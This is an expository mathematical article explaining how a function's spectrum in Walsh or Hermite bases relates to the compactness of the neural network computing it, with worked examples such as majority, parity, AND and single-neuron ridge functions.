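# A function's spectrum in a fixed basis and the compactness of the network that computes it

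## What is a function's spectrum, and what makes a network compact?

A neural network computes a function that turns a list of input numbers into an output. We can describe this function by listing the network's units (its artificial neurons) and the weights on the connections between them. We can also describe it without referring to the network, as a sum of standard functions chosen in advance, each multiplied by a number. These numbers are the function's coefficients, and the full list of them is its spectrum. The name comes from Fourier analysis, which splits a sound into pure tones and records the strength of each.

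A network is compact if it computes its function with few parts. These parts might be units, connections, or the directions in input space along which the network measures its input, and it matters which of them one counts. A function's spectrum can be short when its network is not compact, and long when its network is compact, even for functions of three bits.

### Inner products, coefficients and energy

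Suppose the inputs x are random, with a known distribution. The inner product of two functions f and g is the average of their product over that distribution:

⟨f, g⟩ = E[f(x)g(x)]

Here E is the average, or expected value. The inner product is a dot product of two very long vectors that have one entry for each possible input, with each term in the sum weighted by that input's probability. Two functions are orthogonal when their inner product is zero. A function has unit length when its inner product with itself, which is its mean square, equals 1. An orthonormal basis is a set of unit-length, mutually orthogonal functions whose weighted sums give every function of finite mean square.

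Orthonormality makes the coefficients easy to find. Write f = c₀φ₀ + c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + …, where the φ's are the basis functions, and take the inner product of both sides with one of them, φⱼ. Every term on the right vanishes except one, which leaves

cⱼ = E[f(x)φⱼ(x)].

A coefficient measures how closely f and one basis function, φⱼ, align across the inputs. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025), which uses such coefficients to interpret neurons, describes each as a scaled cosine of the angle between two vectors of outputs. When f and φⱼ take only the values +1 and −1, the coefficient is the probability that they agree minus the probability that they disagree.

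Squaring the expansion and averaging kills all the cross terms in the same way, and what remains is Parseval's identity:

E[f(x)²] = c₀² + c₁² + c₂² + …

The square of a coefficient is its energy, and the energies add up to the function's mean square. If φ₀ is the constant function 1, then c₀ is the mean of f and the energy of all the other coefficients is its variance. For a function with values ±1, the total energy is 1. Parseval's identity also implies that if some coefficients are kept and the rest dropped, the mean squared error equals the energy of the dropped ones. No other weights on the kept basis functions give a smaller error.

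Nothing so far depends on a particular distribution. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) construct such a basis for any collection of independent discrete inputs in which every value has nonzero probability. They find an orthonormal basis for each input, with the constant function first, and then multiply one function from each basis. The resulting basis is specific to the distribution, however, because functions that are orthonormal under one distribution are generally not orthonormal under another.

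### The Walsh and Hermite bases

The Walsh basis is for inputs that are independent fair bits, coded as +1 and −1. It has one member for each subset of the inputs, namely the product of the inputs in that subset. For three bits there are eight:

1; x₁, x₂, x₃; x₁x₂, x₁x₃, x₂x₃; x₁x₂x₃

To check orthogonality, multiply two different members. Any input that appears in both contributes a square, which is 1, and at least one input survives on its own. A product of independent fair bits averages to zero, so the inner product is zero. Each member is a parity function, equal to +1 when its subset contains an even number of −1s. With n bits there are 2ⁿ members, already more than a million at n = 20. The degree of a member is the number of inputs it multiplies. (Much of the literature calls these Fourier or Fourier–Walsh coefficients.)

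For inputs that are independent standard Gaussians, the usual choice is the Hermite basis. Its first members in a single input z are

h₀ = 1, h₁ = z, h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6.

The Hermite polynomials are powers of z, adjusted to be orthogonal and scaled to unit length. Since z² averages 1, subtracting 1 makes it orthogonal to the constant, and subtracting 3z from z³ makes it orthogonal to z. Dividing the degree-k polynomial by √(k!) then gives it unit length (*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, 2026, background section). For example, z³ = 3h₁ + √6·h₃, so its energy is 9 + 6 = 15, which equals the average of z⁶. With several inputs, the basis consists of products such as h₂(z₁)h₁(z₂), whose degree is the sum of the factors' degrees, in this case 3. Unlike the Walsh basis, this basis is infinite.

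O'Donnell (2021), in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, connects the two settings by noting that a sum of many fair bits, divided by the square root of their number, approaches a standard Gaussian, so functions of bits can simulate functions of Gaussians. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) uses Hermite expansions inside networks. It expands the nonlinear step of each unit, because truncating the expansion at a given degree gives the best mean-square approximation of that degree.

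### How spread out is a spectrum?

There are several ways to measure how sparse or diffuse a spectrum is. For all of them, it helps to leave out the constant term and divide each remaining energy by the variance, which gives energy shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1.

The crudest measure is the number of non-zero coefficients. Its weakness is that a coefficient of one millionth counts as much as a coefficient of one half. The effective number of coefficients repairs this:

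effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

If m coefficients have equal shares, the formula gives m, and coefficients with tiny shares hardly affect it. *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (Thornton, 2026) calls this quantity the participation ratio and uses it to grade the lookup tables inside ciphers. Spectral entropy is the Shannon entropy of the shares, −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, in bits. It is zero for a single coefficient and log₂ m for m coefficients with equal shares.

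These numbers can differ widely for the same function. If one coefficient holds 90 per cent of the variance and a hundred others hold 0.1 per cent each, the count of non-zero coefficients is 101, the entropy is 1.13 bits (equivalent to 2.2 equal coefficients), and the effective number is 1.23. All three come from the expression (Σ pₖ^α)^(1/(1−α)), which gives the count when α is 0, the effective number when α is 2, and two to the power of the entropy as α approaches 1. The larger α is, the less the small coefficients matter. The logarithm of this expression is the Rényi entropy, which *Fourier Entropy Bounds via Approximations* (2026) defines for Walsh spectra. Work on Boolean functions usually includes the constant term in the entropy, which makes a difference only when the function's mean is not zero.

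The degree profile gives the total energy at each degree, regardless of how that energy is divided among the coefficients of that degree. Total influence is the sum of each degree multiplied by its energy. For a ±1 function of fair bits, it is also the average number of inputs whose flip would change the output. Ehud Friedgut and Gil Kalai conjectured in 1996 that the spectral entropy of such functions is at most a fixed constant times the total influence. If this is true, a function with its energy at low degrees cannot be too diffuse. *Further evidence towards the Fourier Entropy-Influence conjecture* (2026) is one recent paper on the question.

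### Majority and parity on three bits

The three-bit majority function outputs whichever of +1 and −1 occurs more often among its inputs. Its coefficients take a minute to work out by hand. Majority agrees with x₁ on six of the eight inputs and disagrees on two, so the coefficient of x₁ is (6 − 2)/8 = 1/2, and by symmetry x₂ and x₃ have the same. Flipping all three inputs flips the majority but leaves x₁x₂ unchanged, so agreements and disagreements with x₁x₂ cancel and its coefficient is zero, as are those of the other pairs and the constant. Finally, majority agrees with x₁x₂x₃ only when all three inputs are equal, which is two inputs out of eight, and this gives −1/2. Hence

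majority = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2.

There are four coefficients of equal size, each with energy 1/4, and their signs are invisible in the energies.

Majority is easy to compute with a threshold unit, a neuron that outputs one of two values depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a cutoff. One such unit computes the majority of three inputs when all three weights are 1 and the cutoff is 0.

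Three-bit parity is the function x₁x₂x₃. It is a member of the Walsh basis, so its spectrum has a single non-zero coefficient, equal to 1, which is the fewest a non-zero function can have. Yet no single threshold unit computes it. Suppose a unit with weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and cutoff t did, so that its weighted sum exceeds t exactly when the parity is +1. The four inputs with parity +1 are (+,+,+), (+,−,−), (−,+,−) and (−,−,+). Each position has two pluses and two minuses, so the four weighted sums add up to 0. Each sum exceeds t, so 0 is greater than 4t and t must be negative. The four inputs with parity −1 are the same ones with all signs reversed, so their weighted sums also add up to 0. None of these exceeds t, so 0 is at most 4t and t cannot be negative, a contradiction. Swapping the unit's two output values leads to the same contradiction.

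The third case, the AND function, outputs +1 only when all three inputs are +1. A threshold unit with equal weights and a cutoff of 2 computes it. Its expansion is −3/4 plus one quarter of each of the seven non-constant Walsh functions.

| Function | Non-zero coefficients besides the constant (here also the effective number) | Spectral entropy, constant left out | Energy at degrees 1, 2, 3 | Total influence | Does one threshold unit suffice? |
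|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 4 | 2 bits | 3/4, 0, 1/4 | 1.5 | Yes |
| AND | 7 | 2.81 bits | 3/16, 3/16, 1/16 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Parity | 1 | 0 bits | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | No |

Parity is the simplest of the three functions by the measures of spread, but the most complex by degree profile and total influence. In this tiny sample, total influence agrees with the threshold-unit comparison, but the highest degree alone does not, because it is 3 for all three functions.

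### The function, the smallest network and the trained network

Part of the trouble is that "complexity" can describe three different objects: the function, which pairs inputs with outputs; the smallest network of a given kind that computes the function; and the trained network, with whatever weights training produced.

In a fixed basis, the spectrum depends only on the function and the input distribution. Each coefficient is an average of f(x) times a basis function, so no weight or hidden unit enters the formula. One threshold unit computes majority, but so does a network in which three units each detect whether a particular pair of inputs is +1, and a fourth fires if any of them does. We can also add a thousand pairs of hidden units to either network, giving the two units in each pair identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights so that their contributions cancel. All of these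 networks compute the same function, so they have the same spectrum.

The algorithm of Koriche and Bounia is a practical example of this. It queries a ±1 classifier on chosen inputs and never uses its weights, so anything learned from its results could be learned without access to the inside of the network. For any chosen accuracy θ, it returns, with high probability, an expansion with at most 4/θ² terms in which every coefficient is within θ of the true one.

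A hidden unit's activation is also a function of the inputs, so we can compute its spectrum. That spectrum involves the network's internals only because we chose a unit inside the network.

The spectrum depends on the input distribution as well as the function. Suppose the three bits remain independent but each is +1 with probability 0.9. The products of raw bits are no longer orthogonal, so the right basis uses (x − 0.8)/0.6 in place of each x, which restores a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Substituting this into the formula for majority gives a constant of 0.944, three coefficients of 0.108 at degree 1, three of −0.144 at degree 2 and one of −0.108 at degree 3. The effective number rises from 4 to about 6.5, although the threshold unit that computes majority is unchanged.

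The size of the smallest network, for its part, depends on the kind of network. Parity is out of reach for one threshold unit, but a unit that multiplied its inputs would compute it alone. Units that square their weighted sums come close to that, because

x₁x₂ = [(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²]/4,

so two of them produce a product of two inputs. A statement such as "this function needs a large network" is therefore incomplete until someone names the permitted units, the number of layers and what is being counted. Even then it is a statement about the best network possible, and training need not find that one.

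Researchers have wanted measures of the function as well as measures of the network. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) criticises many existing complexity measures for depending on how a network parameterises its function, and works with Boolean functions directly. McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, measure features inside the network, using the inner product defined above, averaged over the training data. In their small example the output is Θ₀ + Θ₁x + Θ₂cos(x), with trainable parameters Θ and features 1, x and cos(x). They collect the inner products of the features in a matrix and count its non-zero eigenvalues, which gives the number of independent features. If two parameters multiply the same feature, the network has fewer independent features than parameters, and some change of its weights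 leaves the output unchanged. They propose this count, together with the size of the features, as the notion of complexity that governs how wide a region of good weights surrounds a trained solution. The argument holds for networks with perfect training loss and for small changes of the weights. Two networks with identical outputs have the same output spectrum but can differ in this count.

### How low degree came to mean "simple"

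A function's spectrum doesn't depend on the network that computes it, but it is still a useful measure of the function's complexity, and researchers used it this way before applying it to neural networks. O'Donnell credits Mark Karpovsky with proposing total influence as a measure of computational complexity in 1976, and treats a spectrum as simple when nearly all of its energy lies at low degree. This kind of simplicity helps with learning from examples. A function of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ Walsh coefficients, but only 5,051 of them have degree 2 or less. If these hold almost all the energy, a learner can estimate each one as an average over random examples and ignore the rest. Majority is simple in this sense because, for any fixed error, the same degree suffices however many bits it has. Bun (2022), in *Spectral Concentration and Learning*, also teaches approximation by low-degree polynomials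 as one measure of a function's simplicity.

Researchers applied the idea to neural networks when studying why networks generalise, that is, do well on inputs outside their training data. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues reported that networks with random weights compute certain simple functions far more often than others. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, tested how general this "simplicity bias" was. They used degree to define simplicity, though they called this definition "not perfect". They then computed the eigenvalues of kernels, functions that describe infinitely wide networks at the start of training and during it. On fair bits, the eigenfunctions of these kernels are the Walsh functions, and each eigenvalue depends only on the degree of its Walsh function. For the kernel that describes a network before training, the eigenvalue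 is a random network's average energy on that Walsh function.

Networks of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise, were indeed biased towards low degrees. With an S-shaped nonlinearity, large weights and many layers, the bias could become arbitrarily weak, until a random network's function resembled white noise. These results concern which functions random or trained networks compute. Every network in the calculation is infinitely wide, so "simple" cannot mean "having few units".

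In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion by experiment. They gave finite networks random weights and evaluated each one on a regular grid of input points, mostly in two dimensions. They then scored the resulting picture by its average frequency in a Fourier decomposition, its average order in a polynomial decomposition, and how well a standard algorithm compressed the list of outputs. The three scores correlated closely. ReLU networks scored low at every depth and weight size, whereas with tanh, Gaussian or sine units the scores climbed steeply as depth and weights grew. The number of units per layer did not affect the scores, so here too the measurements describe the map from inputs to outputs and not the network's internals.

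Recent papers still use low degree as a measure of simplicity. *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026) defines simplicity bias for functions of bits as a preference for low-degree Walsh terms. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses degree and total influence as proxies for how hard a function is to compute, but notes that AND on N bits is much easier than XOR (parity), although both have degree N.

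Paul, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Walshness*, go furthest and tie the degree profile to the networks themselves. They study quantum states of n two-level systems, which can be treated as functions of n bits, and measure each by a weighted average of degree, with a parameter that sets how heavily high degrees count. At one end of the parameter's range, this is the plain mean degree. They prove that a low value guarantees a compact network and that a shallow network can only have a low value, though the exact reach of such results depends on the definition of compact. They also trained small tanh networks, with two hidden layers of six units, on three functions: a constant, a function that is non-zero on just one input string, and parity. Their mean degrees are 0, n/2 and n, and the final training errors came out in the same order, so in this experiment degree tracked how hard the functions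 were to learn. That is different from how many neurons they need, since a single neuron can represent the second function even though its mean degree grows with n.

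## How can a single neuron have a diffuse spectrum?

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a function of one variable to it, so its output depends on the inputs only through that sum. The Walsh and Hermite bases consist of products of separate inputs, so writing the neuron's output in either basis means multiplying out a function of a sum. Multiplying out (x₁ + x₂)² gives three terms. The square of a sum of 12 inputs has 78 terms, and with 1,000 inputs it has 500,500, although the neuron still computes one sum and one square.

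A function of this kind is a ridge function, meaning that it depends on its inputs only through their projection onto one direction. We can write it as g(u·x), where u is the unit vector along the neuron's weights. The one-variable function g accounts for the size of the weights and the neuron's bias, the constant it adds to the sum. Learning theorists usually call such functions single-index models. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) uses this term and studies how many examples gradient descent needs to find u.

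### From the direction to the coefficients

Suppose the inputs x₁, …, x_d are independent standard Gaussians. Since u has unit length, z = u·x is a standard Gaussian too, and g has an ordinary Hermite expansion in one variable:

g(z) = g₀ + g₁h₁(z) + g₂h₂(z) + …

It remains to write each hₘ(u·x) in terms of the separate inputs. The quickest route is the generating function, a formula in which all the Hermite polynomials appear as the coefficients of one power series. O'Donnell defines the polynomials this way, and after scaling them to unit length the formula is

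exp(tz − t²/2) = Σₘ hₘ(z) tᵐ/√(m!).

Now put z = u·x. Because u₁² + … + u_d² = 1, we can share out the term t²/2 among the inputs, and the exponential splits into one factor per input:

exp(t(u·x) − t²/2) = Πᵢ exp(tuᵢxᵢ − t²uᵢ²/2).

Each factor is the same generating function with tuᵢ in place of t. Expand every factor, multiply out, and collect the terms that carry tᵐ. The result is a sum over all basis functions of degree m. A basis function that has degree b₁ in the first input, b₂ in the second and so on, with b₁ + … + b_d = m, receives the coefficient

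c(b₁, …, b_d) = gₘ × √(m!/(b₁! ⋯ b_d!)) × u₁^b₁ ⋯ u_d^b_d.

The factor gₘ is the amount of degree m in the neuron's nonlinearity. It is the same for all coefficients of that degree, whatever the direction. The product of the u's depends on how heavily the neuron weights each input, counted as often as the basis function uses it. The square root comes from the number of ways to order those inputs. Three different inputs have six orders and the same input three times has only one, so the square root raises the coefficients for products of different inputs.

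For instance, with two inputs and u = (0.6, 0.8), h₂(u·x) has coefficients 0.36 on h₂(x₁), 0.64 on h₂(x₂) and √2 × 0.48 ≈ 0.68 on x₁x₂. Their squares are 0.13, 0.41 and 0.46, which add up to 1.

The squared coefficients at degree m sum to gₘ² for every direction u. To see why, suppose we draw m inputs at random, with replacement, choosing input i with probability uᵢ². The probability of drawing the first input b₁ times, the second b₂ times and so on is m!/(b₁! ⋯ b_d!) × u₁^(2b₁) ⋯ u_d^(2b_d), which is the squared coefficient divided by gₘ². These probabilities sum to 1, so the direction only affects how the energy at degree m is divided among the basis functions of that degree.

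A related identity, which Damian and colleagues use as the key step in a calculation, explains why high degrees spread most. For two unit vectors u and v, the average of hₘ(u·x)hₘ(v·x) is (u·v)ᵐ. Let u be the direction of a neuron that weights 12 inputs equally, and let v be the axis of one of those inputs, so that u·v = 1/√12 ≈ 0.29. The overlap is then 0.29 at degree 1, 0.08 at degree 2 and 0.02 at degree 3. As the degree rises, a polynomial along the neuron's direction overlaps less with the same polynomial along any single input.

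Real inputs rarely have equal variances. In *Learning between the peaks*, Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026) prove the corresponding formula (Theorem 4) for Gaussian inputs whose variances along the principal axes of the data fall off as a power law. They first whiten the inputs by dividing the value along each principal axis by its standard deviation. The formula then has the same form, with uᵢ equal to the neuron's weight on axis i times the standard deviation along that axis. For correlated inputs, the neuron's direction should therefore be compared with the principal axes of the data, and a small weight on a high-variance axis can matter as much as a large weight on a low-variance axis.

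### Twelve inputs and 455 coefficients

Yang, Lei and colleagues (2015), in *Enhancing Sparsity of Hermite Polynomial Expansions by Iterative Rotations*, give an example that one can work through by hand. Let s be the sum of 12 independent standard Gaussians, and let

f = s + 0.25s² + 0.025s³.

This is a ridge function whose direction gives each of the 12 inputs the weight 1/√12. It is a single neuron if we allow the cubic as its activation function. A ReLU network would need several units to approximate the cubic closely, but they could all use the same direction.

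Setting s = √12·z gives f = √12·z + 3z² + 0.3√12·z³. Substituting z² = 1 + √2·h₂ and z³ = 3h₁ + √6·h₃ then gives g₀ = 3, g₁ = 1.9√12 ≈ 6.58, g₂ = 3√2 ≈ 4.24 and g₃ = 0.3√72 ≈ 2.55. The linear coefficient is nearly twice what the term s alone would give, because the cubic term also has a linear part in the Hermite basis. f has a non-zero coefficient on all 455 basis functions of degree 3 or less in 12 variables.

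| Degree | Non-zero coefficients | Their sizes | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 12 | 1.9 each | 12 × 3.61 = 43.32 |
| 2 | 78 | 0.354 for 12 with one input, 0.5 for 66 pairs | 1.5 + 16.5 = 18 |
| 3 | 364 | 0.061 for 12 with one input, 0.106 for 132 with two, 0.15 for 220 with three | 0.045 + 1.485 + 4.95 = 6.48 |

If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along the all-ones direction, the new coordinates are still independent standard Gaussians, so the Hermite basis in them is as valid as the old one. The function depends only on the first new coordinate, so four coefficients, g₀ to g₃, are non-zero and the other 451 are zero.

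The effective number of coefficients is the square of the variance divided by the sum of the squared energies, leaving out the constant. The variance is 43.32 + 18 + 6.48 = 67.8, and its square is 4,596.84. On the original axes, the squared energies add up to 156.39 at degree 1, 4.31 at degree 2 and 0.13 at degree 3, for a total of 160.83, so the effective number is 4,596.84/160.83 ≈ 28.6. On the turned axes, the sum is 43.32² + 18² + 6.48² ≈ 2,242.61, so the effective number is about 2.05. Turning the axes also lowers the spectral entropy from 6.0 bits to 1.24, and reduces the number of coefficients needed to capture 90 per cent of the variance from 88 to two.

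The formula above determines all 455 coefficients from the 12 components of u and the four g's. A list of energies sorted by size doesn't show this regularity, and neither do the measures of spread, because none of them depends on which coefficient belongs to which basis function.

Whether the spread does any harm depends on what one wants to do with the coefficients. Yang and colleagues wanted to estimate them from a limited number of evaluations of f, using standard algorithms that look for a sparse solution. With more than 180 evaluations for the 455 unknowns, the relative error was still close to 100 per cent, which is what one would get by guessing zero everywhere. On the original axes there was no sparse solution to find. (The same algorithms did much better once combined with a procedure that estimates a good rotation from the data.)

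A sparse spectrum does not by itself help other methods, such as kernel ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of functions that the kernel fixes before training. Rizzi and colleagues analyse this method for d inputs whose variance along the j-th principal axis falls off as 1/√j. Learning the degree-2 part of a neuron's function takes on the order of d examples if the neuron's direction is the axis with the most variance, and on the order of d² if it is the axis with the least, although the function has just one coefficient per degree in both cases. A random direction gives a diffuse spectrum and also takes on the order of d² examples. These comparisons assume that Hermite polynomials can replace the kernel's own eigenfunctions, a conjecture that the paper supports numerically but does not prove. If it holds, kernel ridge regression benefits from variance along the neuron's direction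 but not from having few coefficients.

### Non-zero coefficients and real spread

The spectrum does not spread when the direction lies along one input axis. The coefficient of any product involving another input then has a factor of zero, so only one coefficient per degree remains. If every input has some weight, however small, every coefficient up to degree 3 in the example is non-zero, and the count rises from 3 to 454, excluding the constant. The energy spreads much more gradually. In the table, g stays the same and only the direction changes. The first input has a given share of the squared length of u, and the rest is divided equally among the other 11.

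| Share of squared length on the first input | Non-zero coefficients, constant left out | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 2.05 |
| 99% | 454 | 2.10 |
| 90% | 454 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 454 | 8.5 |
| 8.3% (all equal) | 454 | 28.6 |

A count of non-zero coefficients doesn't distinguish the second row from the last. From the effective numbers alone, a reader might think the first two rows are the same function, but the first ignores 11 of its 12 inputs and the second uses all of them. This difference matters if compactness means few connections, because the neuron in the first row needs one incoming weight and the others need 12 each. All five are equally compact if compactness is measured by the number of units or directions.

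Equal weights give the largest effective number, whatever g is. In the picture of random draws, the sum of squared energy shares at degree m is the chance that two independent draws of m inputs contain the same inputs the same number of times. Making any two of the probabilities more nearly equal lowers that chance, so it is smallest when all are equal. Choosing the direction u at random among d inputs doesn't reduce the effective number much. At degree 1 it is typically about d/3, compared with d for equal weights.

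The nonlinearity matters as much as the direction, because a purely linear neuron has at most d non-constant coefficients. In the 12-input example, the effective number of coefficients is 12 at degree 1, about 75 at degree 2 and about 327 at degree 3, so the variance within each degree is spread almost as evenly as possible. The overall effective number is only 28.6 because 64 per cent of the variance is at degree 1, which has only 12 coefficients. A neuron that computed h₃(u·x) alone would have an effective number of about 327. With 1,000 equally weighted inputs, that number would be about 167 million.

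### Majority on eleven bits

Multiplying out has a similar effect when the inputs are bits, each 1 or −1, although repeated inputs drop out because the square of a bit is 1. O'Donnell's first example is the larger of two bits, which equals ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂. A single threshold unit computes this function, and all four possible coefficients are nonzero and equal in size.

One threshold unit can compute the majority of 11 bits, just as it can compute the majority of three. To find the coefficient of a subset that contains x₁, we hold the other ten bits fixed. If those ten bits do not tie, the majority is the same for both values of x₁, and the two contributions cancel. If they tie, the majority equals x₁, and x₁ times itself is 1. The coefficient is therefore the chance of a tie multiplied by the average product of the subset's remaining bits given a tie.

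The chance that ten fair bits tie is 252/1,024 = 63/256, which is the coefficient of each single bit. Jain (2017), in *A Counterexample to the "Majority is Least Stable" Conjecture*, uses the same tie argument for five bits. For a subset of three, two of its bits are among the ten. When the ten tie, two given bits agree with probability 4/9 and differ with probability 5/9, so their product averages −1/9. Multiplying by the chance of a tie gives a coefficient of −7/256. For the full set of 11, the product includes all ten bits, five of them minuses, so it equals −1 and the coefficient is −63/256. Subsets of even size have coefficient zero for the same reason as in the three-bit case, and *Assumption-lean logistic regression with missing covariates* (2026) proves this in general.

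| Degree | Coefficients | Value of each | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 63/256 | 0.666 |
| 3 | 165 | −7/256 | 0.123 |
| 5 | 462 | 3/256 | 0.063 |
| 7 | 330 | −3/256 | 0.045 |
| 9 | 55 | 7/256 | 0.041 |
| 11 | 1 | −63/256 | 0.061 |

That makes 1,024 of the 2,048 coefficients non-zero, but the effective number is only 22.6. The 11 single-bit terms, at degree 1, hold two thirds of the energy. Adding the product of all 11 bits brings the share to 73 per cent, and the other 1,012 coefficients share the remaining 27 per cent. The gap between the non-zero count and the effective number widens quickly with more bits. The majority of 101 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ non-zero coefficients, about 10³⁰, and an effective number of about 244.

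Fang and Wang (2026), in *A Two-regime Khintchine Inequality*, prove that every threshold unit with outputs ±1 has at least 0.551 of its energy at degrees 0 and 1. Itai Benjamini, Gil Kalai and Oded Schramm conjectured that the true minimum is 2/π ≈ 0.637, the value that majority approaches as the number of bits grows. The proven bound limits how widely the spectrum can spread. If the unit outputs +1 and −1 equally often, the constant term is zero, so the n single-bit coefficients hold at least 0.551 of the energy. The effective number of coefficients then cannot exceed n/0.551², or about 3.3 times the number of inputs, however many coefficients are non-zero.

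Those low-degree coefficients are also enough to identify the function. Chao-Kong Chow proved in 1961 that no two different threshold functions have the same coefficients at degrees 0 and 1. For 11-bit majority, those 12 coefficients therefore determine the other 2,036, provided one knows in advance that the function is a threshold function. Recovering a set of weights from the 12 coefficients is harder, and O'Donnell and Servedio's *The Chow Parameters Problem* gave the first efficient algorithm for doing so approximately.

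On bits, equal weights do not always give the least energy at degree 1. Jain compares the majority of five bits with a threshold unit that has weights 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Majority has 45/64 of its energy at degree 1, and the unequal unit has 44/64. Changing the weights therefore moves energy between degrees, which cannot happen with Gaussian inputs. Majority is still more spread out by the effective number. Working out both expansions gives majority 16 non-zero coefficients and an effective number of 8.3, while the unequal unit has 10 non-zero coefficients and an effective number of 6.4.

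### A unit with perfectly even energy

The bound of 3.3 times the number of inputs applies only to units whose two outputs are equally likely. A unit that almost always gives the same output can have a far more diffuse spectrum. Consider the AND function on n bits, this time with an output of 1 when all bits are on (equal to +1) and 0 otherwise. For a single bit, (1 + xᵢ)/2 is 1 if the bit is on and 0 if it is off, so the function is the product

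(1 + x₁)/2 × (1 + x₂)/2 × ⋯ × (1 + xₙ)/2.

Multiplying out the brackets produces each of the 2ⁿ Walsh functions exactly once, with coefficient 2⁻ⁿ. With 20 bits there are 1,048,576 equal coefficients, each slightly less than one millionth. Leaving out the constant, the effective number is 2ⁿ − 1, the largest possible for any function of n bits. Low degrees hold hardly any of the variance. When n is 20, degrees 1 and 2 together hold 0.02 per cent of it.

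A single unit can still compute this function. The sum of the inputs is n when all bits are on and at most n − 2 otherwise, so a threshold unit with weights of 1 and a cutoff of n − 1 separates the two cases. A ReLU unit with the same weights and a bias of −(n − 1) outputs exactly 1 when all bits are on and 0 otherwise.

The total energy matters here as well as the shares. Each of the 2ⁿ coefficients has energy 4⁻ⁿ, so the total is 2⁻ⁿ, which is the chance that all bits are on. For 20 bits, a network that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of less than one in a million. The energy shares describe how the function varies, but dividing by the variance hides how rarely it does. If we recode the outputs as ±1, the constant term becomes about −0.999998 and holds nearly all the energy, which is how the unit satisfies Fang and Wang's bound. Dropping the whole non-constant spectrum would barely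 change the mean squared error, but the unit would no longer detect the one input it is meant to detect.

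## Would a better choice of fixed basis remove the problem?

In the 12-input example, rotating the axes cut the effective number of coefficients from 28.6 to about 2. But we chose that rotation to suit one neuron, and it can spread another neuron's spectrum over more coefficients. For example, a second neuron that applies the same g to x₁ alone has an effective number of 2.05 on the original axes. The new axes can be the rows of a 12 × 12 Hadamard matrix, a grid of +1s and −1s whose rows are mutually orthogonal, with every entry divided by √12. The first row can be all +1s, which is the direction of the first neuron. The x₁ axis then has a weight of ±1/√12 on every new axis, which raises the second neuron's effective number to 28.6.

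A better choice of the other 11 axes would leave the second neuron with an effective number of 2.5. But 12 axes can line up with at most 12 directions, which must all be at right angles to each other. A neuron that weights all 12 axes equally has an effective number of 28.6, however we turn the axes.

For linear neurons, a short calculation covers every orthonormal basis, not just the rotated Hermite bases. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be any such basis and let u be a random direction. The coefficient of u·x on φᵢ is u·aᵢ, where the vector aᵢ lists the inner products of φᵢ with the d inputs. The average of (u·aᵢ)⁴ over directions is 3|aᵢ|⁴/(d(d + 2)). No |aᵢ| exceeds 1 and the |aᵢ|² add up to d, so the sum of squared energy shares is at most 3/(d + 2) on average. The average effective number is therefore at least (d + 2)/3 in any basis, or 334 for 1,000 inputs. This penalty is mild, because the d inputs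 themselves are enough to express every linear neuron. For ReLU neurons the penalty can be exponential in d.

### Single ReLU neurons

Suppose we fix r functions f₁, …, f_r before seeing a neuron, and then approximate the neuron by u₁f₁ + … + u_r f_r, adjusting only the coefficients u. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved a limit on this method for d independent standard Gaussian inputs. The fixed functions can be polynomials, kernel functions or deep networks with random weights, as long as their mean squares are not exponentially large. For large enough d, there is a ReLU neuron, with a weight vector of length d³ and a bias of size at most 6d⁴ + 1, for which a mean squared error of 1/50 or less requires

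r × (largest |uᵢ|) ≥ exp(cd)/(200d⁴).

Here c is a positive constant independent of d. (The paper's introduction gives the length of the weight vector as d², but the theorems use d³.) So either the number of functions or the largest coefficient must be exponential in d. If the fixed functions begin with a random linear map of the input, as in a network with a random first layer, the same holds for every weight vector of length d³. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) later showed in *Approximate is Good Enough* that, with weights and biases of similar size, the number of functions must be exponential however large the coefficients are, as Yehudai and Shamir had conjectured.

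The proof rests on the fact that rapid waves along different directions are almost orthogonal. For two cosine waves, the inner product is

E[cos(w·x)cos(v·x)] = ½exp(−|w − v|²/2) + ½exp(−|w + v|²/2).

With 12 inputs and weight vectors of length 12, the overlap between two waves is 1/2 when their weight vectors coincide and less than 1/10,000 when the vectors are 20 degrees apart. The number of waves that barely overlap one another grows exponentially with the dimension. A fixed function has a fixed amount of energy spread across these waves, so in high dimensions its overlap with a typical one is tiny.

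Yehudai and Shamir build a triangle wave out of about 6d² ReLU neurons. The neurons share one weight vector of length d, which sets the wave's direction, and differ only in their biases and output weights. The first neuron gives a slope of 1, and every two units along the direction another one flips the slope between 1 and −1. Averaged over directions, the squared inner product of the wave with any fixed function is at most 20·exp(−cd) times that function's mean square. So for some direction, a sum of fixed functions with moderate coefficients hardly overlaps with the wave, and the error stays close to the wave's own mean square, which is at least 1/6. If the fixed functions could approximate every neuron in the wave well enough, the sum of these approximations would approximate the wave. Therefore, there is at least one neuron that they can't approximate that well with moderate coefficients.

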